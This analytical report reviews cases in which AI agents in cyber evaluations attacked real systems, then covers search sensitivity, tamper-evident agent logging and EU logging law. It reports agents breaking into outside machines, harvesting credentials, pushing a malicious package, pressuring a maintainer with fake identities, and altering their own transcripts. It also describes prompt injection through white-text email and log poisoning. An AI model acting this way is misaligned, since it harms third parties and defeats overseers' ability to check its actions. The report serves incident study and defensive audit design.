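In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents independently. In the process, it found a set of runs that the July search had left out, although they also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed on 9 September that one of these runs, from January, contained a fourth incident.

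In that run, Claude accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a network address that clashed with another's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but an error in Anthropic's test software blocked the command, and it tried seven more times. It also found a route to the internet and entered a third party's machine, where it found a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials and changed settings to make the machine easier to reach. The run ended only when Claude used up its token allowance.

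The July search missed this incident because it never examined the transcript, so a better reader would not have helped. Nothing suggests that the transcript was hard to understand. Anthropic found the incident when it scanned the missing set, just as it had found the other three within about a day. This was an unusual failure of coverage, since the run had left a record and Anthropic had kept it.

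Anthropic had also kept its records from January long enough to find them in August. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, and under that limit any record from January would have expired by 30 July.

Anthropic attributes the gap to its "agentic search", which it chose because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. This presumably means that an AI agent decided which stored files to look at, instead of a program working through a complete list. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts the search left out. Better software might also have missed some runs, because Anthropic was looking for runs that could have had internet access, and the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which runs had it.

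Anthropic might have found the gap in July with a simple check. It could have picked 100 cybersecurity runs at random from a separate list, such as the records of the computers that ran them, and looked for each one among the 141,006. The chance of noticing the gap would have been over 99% if the search had left out 5% of the runs, and 63% if it had left out 1%. Wijk and colleagues used a similar check on the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

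The July announcement was accurate about what Anthropic had searched and found, and Anthropic said that it reflected only the company's understanding at the time. But readers could not tell that the 141,006 runs were an incomplete set, and such a precise number could easily suggest that the set was complete. The need for speed only partly excuses this, because Anthropic had already contacted the affected organisations by 27 July. It could have taken longer over the public account, or explained in it how it had chosen the runs.

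### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, the logs of agents that other agents had started, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

The search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports no others "of similar or worse severity".

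Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began searching 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the search as what it took to find them. A scan of the newly discovered set had already turned up the fourth, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains below its headline. If Anthropic had started in July with a complete list of its cybersecurity runs, the January incident would probably have taken little more work to find than the others. The larger search provided some assurance that there wasn't a fifth.

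That assurance is much better than July's because Anthropic searched the transcripts for signs that Claude had used the internet, instead of deciding in advance which environments might have been connected. But the first stage can flag only what appears in a transcript, and a script can contact an outside server without the address appearing there. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how often the first stage missed a connection or how often Claude misjudged a transcript in the second stage.

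Finding the four known incidents again is a modest test of the search. A search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the result rules out only sensitivities below about 47%. The test also wasn't blind, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search. A stronger test would have been to hide invented break-ins, with details the search's designers didn't know, among the 481 million transcripts.

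The result is also limited to cases of "similar or worse severity", and Anthropic doesn't say how many less severe cases it found. In a separate scan of its recent internal evaluations, reported on 31 August, it found that models had made use of several setup errors in its test environments, none of which had led to a compromise of an outside system. The list of what the larger search covered doesn't mention customers' runs, so its result offers little assurance to a company that uses Claude as an agent.

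Outsiders could confirm one of the incidents because Mythos 5 had published its malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents had correctly identified the package as mlflow-ui. Outsiders could not have found the January break-in this way because, as far as Anthropic's account shows, its traces were in the victim's systems and in a transcript that only Anthropic held.

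### What the first search's record implies

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs involved. The incident count is the better measure of the search's coverage, because the four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company during the same exercise. A search that found one of them was likely to find the others.

The July search found at most 75% of the incidents, because the four known incidents are only those that at least one of Anthropic's searches detected. If every search missed two more, the July search found three of six, or 50%. Discovering another incident from that period would lower the figure unless the July search had also found it.

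The figure is even less certain as a forecast of how well a similar search would do elsewhere. Three successes out of four are statistically compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Suppose a company starts with a 10% probability of compromise, runs the same kind of search and finds nothing. That probability would fall to 2.7% if the search had a sensitivity of 75%, but only to 5.3% if the sensitivity were 50%.

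These figures also combine two very different rates, the share of compromised runs that the search examined and the share of those that it recognised. The July search recognised all six of the compromised runs known to be among the transcripts it examined. It fell short only because it didn't examine the January run. A company that tested only its transcript reader, perhaps on planted attacks, could have measured a recognition rate close to 100% and still missed that run.

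### The same transcripts, a different explanation

In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It also took some comfort that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

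By September Anthropic had changed its mind, although the transcripts of these three incidents were the same. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their task and reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It writes that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Much of the new evidence came from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one tool-call result at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had included a clear statement of this for only about 1% of its actions.

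The researchers also edited the transcript at two points and let the model continue from there. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

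The same method undermined July's most hopeful finding, that the internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In the other replays, it might have stopped later if each new action gave it another chance to reconsider, but Anthropic can't tell whether those chances were independent.

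Opus 4.7, by contrast, openly described its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the share of continuations in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference.

None of these experiments established what the models believed. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording, and Anthropic considers its attempts to read the models' internal states inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, whether because training had improved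 or because the newer models more often realised they were being tested.

A complete transcript is much better evidence of what an agent did than of why. The actions matter most for a claim that no compromise happened, but a deployer that misreads the reason may fix the wrong thing. Sealing the environments and writing clearer prompts might have been enough if the July explanation had been right. If the September one is right, the same behaviour could appear in other settings. Anthropic has also added tests for it and expanded its alignment training.

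A day after publishing its September account, Anthropic corrected the time the malicious package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. It also corrected the number of neighbouring systems the internal research model had entered from several to one.

### What AISI and other developers have said

Anthropic encouraged other developers to search their own runs. AISI had already discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the discovery to general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

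AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused.

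AISI could check all its relevant runs more easily than Anthropic could, because it had a short, known list of them and had deliberately given them all internet access. Its older evaluations are harder to check. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. No result of that audit is known. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI's update of 1 October, says that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most evaluations.

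Meta confirmed an incident in early August, only after The Information had reported it earlier the same day, and said it was investigating, according to CTV News. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had told one of its models to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) adds that the model made unauthorised changes to the company's internal systems, and that Irregular called this exactly the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. In its reported statements, Meta doesn't say how many past runs it searched or whether it found the incident through a search.

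Anthropic's transcripts show that while Opus 4.7 was inside the real company's system, it found accounts that earlier intruders had apparently created, including one named "ctf@example.com" (CTF usually stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. Those agents could have been Claude in its other three runs or another developer's model. It isn't clear from the published reports whether Meta's model attacked the same company. The victim could help settle this by giving Irregular the accounts' creation dates to compare with the dates of each developer's test runs.

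OpenAI has searched millions of its past runs since the Hugging Face attack. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft do not appear to have published anything about similar searches. They may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or they may not have searched at all. Any developer that used Irregular's environments before July is more likely to have had an incident, because the same kind of error affected at least two of Irregular's customers.

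### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. It lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could therefore check whether Anthropic's searches were complete, as well as study the models' behaviour. AISI also said it intended to ask METR to review its incident.

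If the work began at once, the first eight weeks ended in early November. No findings from METR on the four incidents appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR has published two other studies of Anthropic in the meantime, but neither investigated the incidents. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's own August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but made no redactions.

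The second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It had much greater access than the first, and more of its evidence stayed secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. If the incident investigation ends the same way, readers may learn whether METR considers Anthropic's searches complete, but not see the evidence for that judgement.

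## What an agent would have to record for the claim to be checked

METR can check whether Anthropic's searches were complete only if the records it receives are complete and unaltered. Because of the gaps in current agent products, many deployers couldn't give an outside investigator such records. The mail assistant's run is a useful guide to what those records would need to contain, because every step of that attack is known.

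### The fields and the questions they answer

The assistant read a message containing white text, opened the pricing plan and sent a summary to a stranger. An investigator would need the following fields to check a claim that nothing like this happened.

| Field | In the mail assistant's run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorisation | The assistant, acting for one employee; the employee's request for a digest; permission to read files and send mail | Who acted, for whom, and with what permission? |
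| Model and configuration | Versions of the model and harness, the system prompt, the list of tools | Was the flawed version running, and had anyone changed its settings? |
| Everything read, with its source | The full text of each message, including the white text, and its sender | Where did the instruction come from? |
| Tool calls and results | The request to open the plan, and the text that came back | What did the agent do, and what did it learn? |
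| Outbound requests | The stranger's address and the text of the summary | What left the company, and where did it go? |
| Memory changes | None here; otherwise the saved text and the source that prompted it | Could the attack continue in later runs? |
| Approvals | None here; otherwise who approved, when, and what they saw | Did a person agree to this action? |

The identity field has to name both the agent and the employee. The file service's log names only the employee's account, so an investigator can't tell whether the employee or the agent opened the plan. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records with one entry for the agent and another for the user it acts for.

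Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a recorder with a similar set of eight fields (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, along with the verdict of any safety check. For approvals, it saves the text the approver saw. This matters because someone who approved "send the summary" without seeing the address did not approve the recipient.

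The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Tools such as AgentTracer need that reasoning, so they couldn't work on these records. But an investigator doesn't need it to tell whether the assistant sent the summary.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard format that keeps much less. Each record must identify the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, but it must not contain raw inputs or outputs. A tool call's arguments are recorded only as a hash, a short value computed from the data. In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. If the mail assistant's log met only this minimum, it would show a call to the mail tool but not the stranger's address. The draft lets companies keep the full text in a separate system, and an investigator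 would need access to both that system and the log.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or change them, and OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. But an agent with a shell may be able to edit a harness on the same machine. A separate gateway between the harness and the tools is safer if it runs on another machine and the agent has no permission to change the gateway's log.

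For the mail assistant, the gateway would handle each tool call in this order:

1. It receives the request to send the summary.
2. It writes a record with the full arguments, including the address.
3. It waits until the log confirms that it has stored the record.
4. It forwards the request to the mail service.
5. It writes a second record with the result.

If the gateway can't store the first record, it refuses the call. A crash may then leave a record of a call that never happened, but it can't leave a completed call without a record. The disadvantage is that a logging failure also stops the assistant from working. Sharif requires the first record only for some actions, including refusals and, in systems that European law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent.

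The gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it, so the gateway should hold the credentials for the mail and file services, and the company's network should block the agent's other connections. Keeping the credentials in the gateway also prevents an attacker who breaks into the agent from stealing them there. If the vendor hosts the product, only the vendor can install such a gateway.

### Hash chains

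Someone who breaks into the gateway's log could still edit it. A hash chain can make this detectable. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record and *H* is the hash function, the logging software computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. Suppose record 3 is the request to open the pricing plan and record 4 is the request to send the summary. If an intruder edits record 3, its hash no longer matches the stored *h*₃. If the intruder replaces *h*₃ as well, *h*₄ no longer matches, and so on to the end.

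An intruder who controls a hash-chained log can edit an entry and then recompute every hash from that entry onward, because the hash function is public. A deployer can detect the edit from the chain only if someone else kept a copy of one of the hashes that the intruder replaced.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, describes how to protect old records on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each record, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and deletes the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who finds the current key can't work out earlier ones. A trusted computer elsewhere has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

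The intruder can still delete old records, but can't forge replacements that would pass the check. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires storage that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. No method can protect records written after the takeover either, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants.

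### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one record against the end of a long chain means processing everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Suppose a log has four records. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software first hashes each record. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and combines those into a single hash, the tree head, which changes if any record changes.

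An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. To prove that record 3 is in a log of four records, the log's owner supplies the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The investigator hashes record 3, combines that hash with these two in turn, and checks that the result equals the head. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a proof for one record in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a simple chain of hashed records, the investigator would need about half a million hashes on average, or 16 MB.

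*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that produced a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

They also described what engineers now call a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the head when the log had four records, and it now has eight. The owner supplies the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old head and checks that the result is the new head. If anyone had changed one of the first four records, the two wouldn't match. (Other sizes need a few more hashes.)

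Even with these proofs, the owner could keep two logs, one with the message to the stranger and one without, and show each to a different person. Each log would pass every check on its own. To expose this, Crosby and Wallach have auditors exchange the heads they received, or have the owner publish them. *Certificate Transparency* already uses such logs to record the certificates that identify websites, and it protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

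Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. They used a public blockchain as the outside witness and stored only the heads on it.

| Tampering | Caught by a hash chain | With a Merkle tree added | With an outside witness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
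| Reordering records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not reveal changes to the final record because no later hash depended on it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness. Its log revealed every kind of altered entry the researchers tried, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. If the owner also gives the witness the number of records, the witness can detect that the log has become shorter.

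The witness can't protect records newer than the last head it received. If the gateway writes one record a second and sends a head after every 100, an intruder who controls it can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. The mail assistant's whole attack might fit into that time, although the assistant couldn't reach the gateway's log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, so a deployer doesn't necessarily need a blockchain. They say an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where two parties can agree on a witness in advance. A company could even email each new head of the chain to its auditor.

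### Missing and false records

These proofs show only that nobody has changed the log since the witness received its head, not that the records were true or complete to begin with. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could "insert garbage" into their log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't promise completeness.

Sequence numbers reveal some missing records. If the gateway numbers each request on arrival, before writing the record, a log that jumps from 40 to 42 is missing record 41. In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record that includes the total number of records. A session without one counts as orphaned, and monitoring software should flag it.

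Numbering log entries doesn't reveal a gap if the log stops entirely, because no later entry arrives. A disabled logger then looks the same as an idle assistant. To tell them apart, the gateway can send a short "still running" message every minute, even when the assistant is idle, and the central log can raise an alarm if two or three fail to arrive.

Trusted hardware could make it harder to disable the logger secretly. Some processors have a protected area that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. *AI Identity* (2026) describes using this to verify remotely that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest doing the same for the gateway, though they haven't built it. An investigator could then check that the gateway was running a published version of its software, instead of trusting the company not to have disabled logging. Such a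 proof wouldn't rule out a prompt injection, because the mail assistant's software was unmodified when it obeyed the white text.

None of these methods detects an action that bypassed the gateway. For that, the investigator needs somebody else's records.

### Matching the agent's log with other logs

The file and mail services keep their own logs, which the assistant can't edit. Suppose an investigator compares them with the assistant's log for one run.

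| Time | Assistant's log | File service's log | Mail service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Read 12 messages | | 12 messages read |
| 09:00:09 | Opened the pricing plan | Pricing plan read | |
| 09:00:15 | No entry | | Message sent to an outside address |
| 09:00:21 | Returned the digest | | |

The assistant's log has no record of the message sent at 09:00:15. The record may have been lost, a thief may have used the assistant's token directly, or another program may share the token. The investigator can read the message in the mailbox and check which network address the request came from. If the request came from the gateway, the fault is probably in the log. If it came from an unfamiliar server, a stolen token is more likely.

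Conversely, if the assistant's log has an entry that the service's log lacks, the call may have failed, the service may have lost its record, or the assistant's entry may be false.

If the assistant's log had included the message to the stranger, all three logs would have matched even though the assistant was compromised. The investigator would still have to compare the actions with the employee's request.

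Matching the assistant's log against the mail service's log can improve coverage. If the assistant's log misses 5% of sent messages and the mail service's independently misses 2%, only 0.1% are missing from both. The gain is smaller if the same failure affects both logs, and it disappears if an attacker finds an action that neither records.

Clocks differ and programs retry failed calls, so matching records by time alone can produce false mismatches. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose passing an identifier for the run along with every request, so that the user's, agent's and service's records all contain it. They acknowledge that their design fails if all the parties collude or if a service refuses to record what happened. An attacker's own web server is one such service, so if the assistant leaks the plan in a request to it, the deployer needs its own network log to see the leak.

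Another difficulty is getting the services to share their logs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service issue a signed receipt for each call it receives. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public tamper-evident log. The owner collects all the receipts for the agent's token. If a thief had used the mail assistant's token, the owner would find a receipt for a message that the assistant never sent. But this works only with services that adopt the scheme, and an attacker has no reason to issue receipts from their own server.

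### Measuring a search with planted attacks

A deployer can measure the sensitivity of its search by planting harmless attacks and counting how many it finds.

Staff who aren't involved in the search could send the mail assistant messages with white text telling it to email a dummy price list to an address the company controls. The test counts only if the assistant obeys, because otherwise there is no compromise to find. A run in which it obeys should leave the same kinds of records as a real attack.

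Suppose 50 planted attacks succeed and the search finds 46 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 98%. If the search finds nothing except planted attacks, a 10% prior probability of compromise falls to about 0.9%, or to 2.1% if the true sensitivity is at the bottom of the interval.

The search may do worse than its average on quiet attacks, which a careful thief would presumably choose. If 40 of the attacks were loud and the search found them all, it found only 6 of the 10 quiet ones. Its sensitivity to quiet attacks is then about 60%, but with so few tests the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

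The attacks have to go through the live system. Adding fake transcripts to the set that the searchers read would test only whether they recognize an attack, but Anthropic's July search fell short on coverage.

Deployers would have to plant a few test attacks every month, before they knew which flaw they would need to investigate. If a company learns in June about a flaw that had been open since January, attacks planted in June can't show whether January's records were complete or still exist.

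To be useful to customers, a published sensitivity figure would need to state:

- how many attacks of each kind the company planted, and how many succeeded against the agent
- who planted them, and what the searchers knew about them
- which systems and dates the test covered
- how many attacks of each kind the search found, with a margin of error
- how many false alarms it raised, since a search that flags every run finds every attack
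- what has changed in the agent, the logs or the search since the test

A company might be tempted not to report planted attacks that the search missed. To rule this out, it could publish a hash of the full list before the search and reveal the list afterwards. It would need to add a long random number to the list before hashing, so that searchers couldn't check guesses against the hash.

The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security issues still lack standard methods for adversarial testing, so figures from different companies might not be comparable at first. The *Agent Flight Recorder* used a similar method in its tampering test, but measured whether the software detected changes to a log, not whether anyone recognised a compromised run.

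### What the proposals cost and how far they have got

Recording events takes too little computing time to be a serious obstacle. The full *Agent Flight Recorder* typically took 48 microseconds to record an event. About every hundredth event took some 30 milliseconds because the software also prepared a signed message for the blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues say a real product could send this message in the background. They estimate that storing the heads for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

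In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the security checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Both timing tests ran on a single computer, and neither shows how the systems would perform with thousands of agents.

Separate, named fields also made the records easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log by keyword for a particular safety check and got 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. Searching the corresponding field in their own format returned just that one. But they had planted the incidents and written the queries themselves, so investigators facing an unfamiliar attack might do less well.

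No common standard for these records exists yet. Sharif has submitted one draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and Kühlewind and Birkholz have submitted another. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Sharif posted the first version of his draft in March 2026 and revised it in August, adding the rules on recording before an action and on independent recorders. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, from September, is a plan for future standards, and its field names are placeholders.

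OpenTelemetry may have more influence, because products such as Claude Cowork already use it. Its conventions give common names to the data that AI software logs, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends them to agents. According to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the conventions also covered memory operations in August 2026 but still had "Development" status.

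OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* already has fields for much of what an investigator of the mail assistant would want, but the most important ones, which hold prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results, are optional and empty by default. It advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user chooses to, because they are often large and sensitive. For products in real use, it recommends storing this content separately and putting only a reference in the log.

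A company can also set OpenTelemetry to keep only a sample of its records, which is reasonable for finding slow or faulty software. But if it keeps one run in ten, coverage is 10%, and any search of those records has a sensitivity of at most 10% for attacks confined to a single run.

### Privacy and storage

Full records of an assistant's work would include employees' mail, customers' details and much else unrelated to an attack, which is probably the strongest objection to keeping them. A company can reduce the risk by putting only hashes in the tamper-evident log and storing the encrypted content elsewhere. The *Agent Flight Recorder* can give each event its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The other events are protected only while the company controls which keys are disclosed, because a court that obtained the master key for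 a batch could read everything in it.

Encryption also lets a company delete someone's data by destroying the key, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the hashes intact. The company also has to destroy or replace the batch's master key, because the software can use it to recompute each event's key. Sharif instead replaces the deleted record with a marker that preserves its hash. An intruder who could write such markers could make destroying evidence look like a routine deletion, so an investigator would need a separate list of approved deletions.

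Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering even a hash in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when. An identifier shared among several services could also let them track what a user does across them. The researchers suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link the identifiers.

A year of records for 1,000 employees could fit on one ordinary disk. If each employee used the mail assistant 20 times a day for 250 working days, there would be 5 million runs. With ten events per run and 512 bytes per event, as in the *Agent Flight Recorder*, the tamper-evident log would take up about 26 GB. Storing the text from each run would add about a terabyte, assuming 200 KB per run. The log would receive fewer than two events a second on average, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009.

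A single long run of a coding agent may contain millions of tokens. Much of this text is repeated because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model on every turn. A recorder can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash afterwards.

### Secrets and instructions inside the log

Tool calls often contain passwords and access tokens, so a complete log is an attractive target for thieves. The recorder can replace each secret with a fingerprint before storing the call. Investigators can still see when two actions used the same token, as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to do with their credentials.

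An ordinary hash protects a long random token but not a short password or an email address, because a thief can hash a list of likely values and look for a match. Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data is therefore too reassuring. A hash that also depends on a secret key avoids this problem, provided the key is stored away from the log.

The log can also carry an attack. OpenClaw agents could read their own logs to help fix faults. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach an agent over the internet add nearly 15 KB of text to its log by sending a specially written web request. If the agent later read that log, the text would become part of the model's input. In the researchers' test, OpenClaw detected the planted instruction and did not follow it, and its developers have since fixed the flaw.

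An AI model that searches the mail assistant's records would face the same risk, because a complete record includes the white text. Deleting suspicious text from the log would destroy the evidence. It is safer to let the model read the log but give it no tools for sending messages, opening web addresses or changing records. A hidden instruction could still make it report a compromised run as clean, so some planted attacks should contain instructions aimed at this model.

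## What the law requires deployers to keep, investigate and disclose

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on AI logs, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, most deployers' duties come from older privacy and securities laws, and many of those duties begin only when a company learns that something has gone wrong.

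### What a system has to record

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls. The Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control.

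Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. There is no such list for agents, so a vendor could argue that a log showing the mail tool ran at 09:00:15 is sufficient even without the recipient's address. The argument seems weak, since without the address nobody could tell that the pricing plan had gone to a stranger. But technical standards that might settle the question are late.

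The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the AI system itself generates. It would usually not cover the file service's access log or the mail service's record of sent messages, although an investigator needs these to find what is missing from the agent's own log.

Official guidance on agents is not binding. On 1 May 2026, CISA announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide by six national cyber agencies. The UK's David C is more specific and suggests logging the model's full input and output and its tool use.

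The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must follow. It requires an audit record to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who was involved. The mail assistant's log could satisfy most of this without containing the white text. NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to agents in August 2025, and in February 2026 it asked the public how agents could log their actions verifiably.

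### Ordinary office and coding agents

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but not summarising mail or writing code. A second high-risk category covers safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent sold only for office work or programming would therefore probably fall outside the logging rules.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an assistant as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them. Read literally, this could cover many of the assistants now on sale. However, the guidelines are not binding,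 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A deployer can also bring an ordinary assistant under the rules by changing its purpose. If a company's personnel department starts using the mail assistant to rank job applicants, the company may take on the vendor's legal duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for a product whose logging it can't change. Having a manager make the final decision would not prevent this, because human involvement does not affect the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft.

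The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Vendors of cloud agents often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules cover an agent may depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

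### How long the records have to last

Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems must keep their logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws can change this minimum, particularly data protection law, which generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

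Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so Microsoft's 180-day default for keeping Copilot audit records would fall just short. OpenAI's 30-day retention would be far too short unless someone kept a copy. A six-month log would have covered the five months Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak, but only if a customer searched it soon after the fix.

The minimum retention period is also much shorter than the time regulators have to act. The July regulation lets the Commission's AI Office fine infringements involving the systems it supervises directly up to five years after they occur. If the Office opened a case two years after a compromise, a deployer that had kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the relevant ones 18 months earlier.

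### Who has to prove what when the logs are missing

US health-privacy law presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure of patient information is a breach, according to the *Breach Notification Rule* page from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The organisation that held the data must notify patients unless it demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised.

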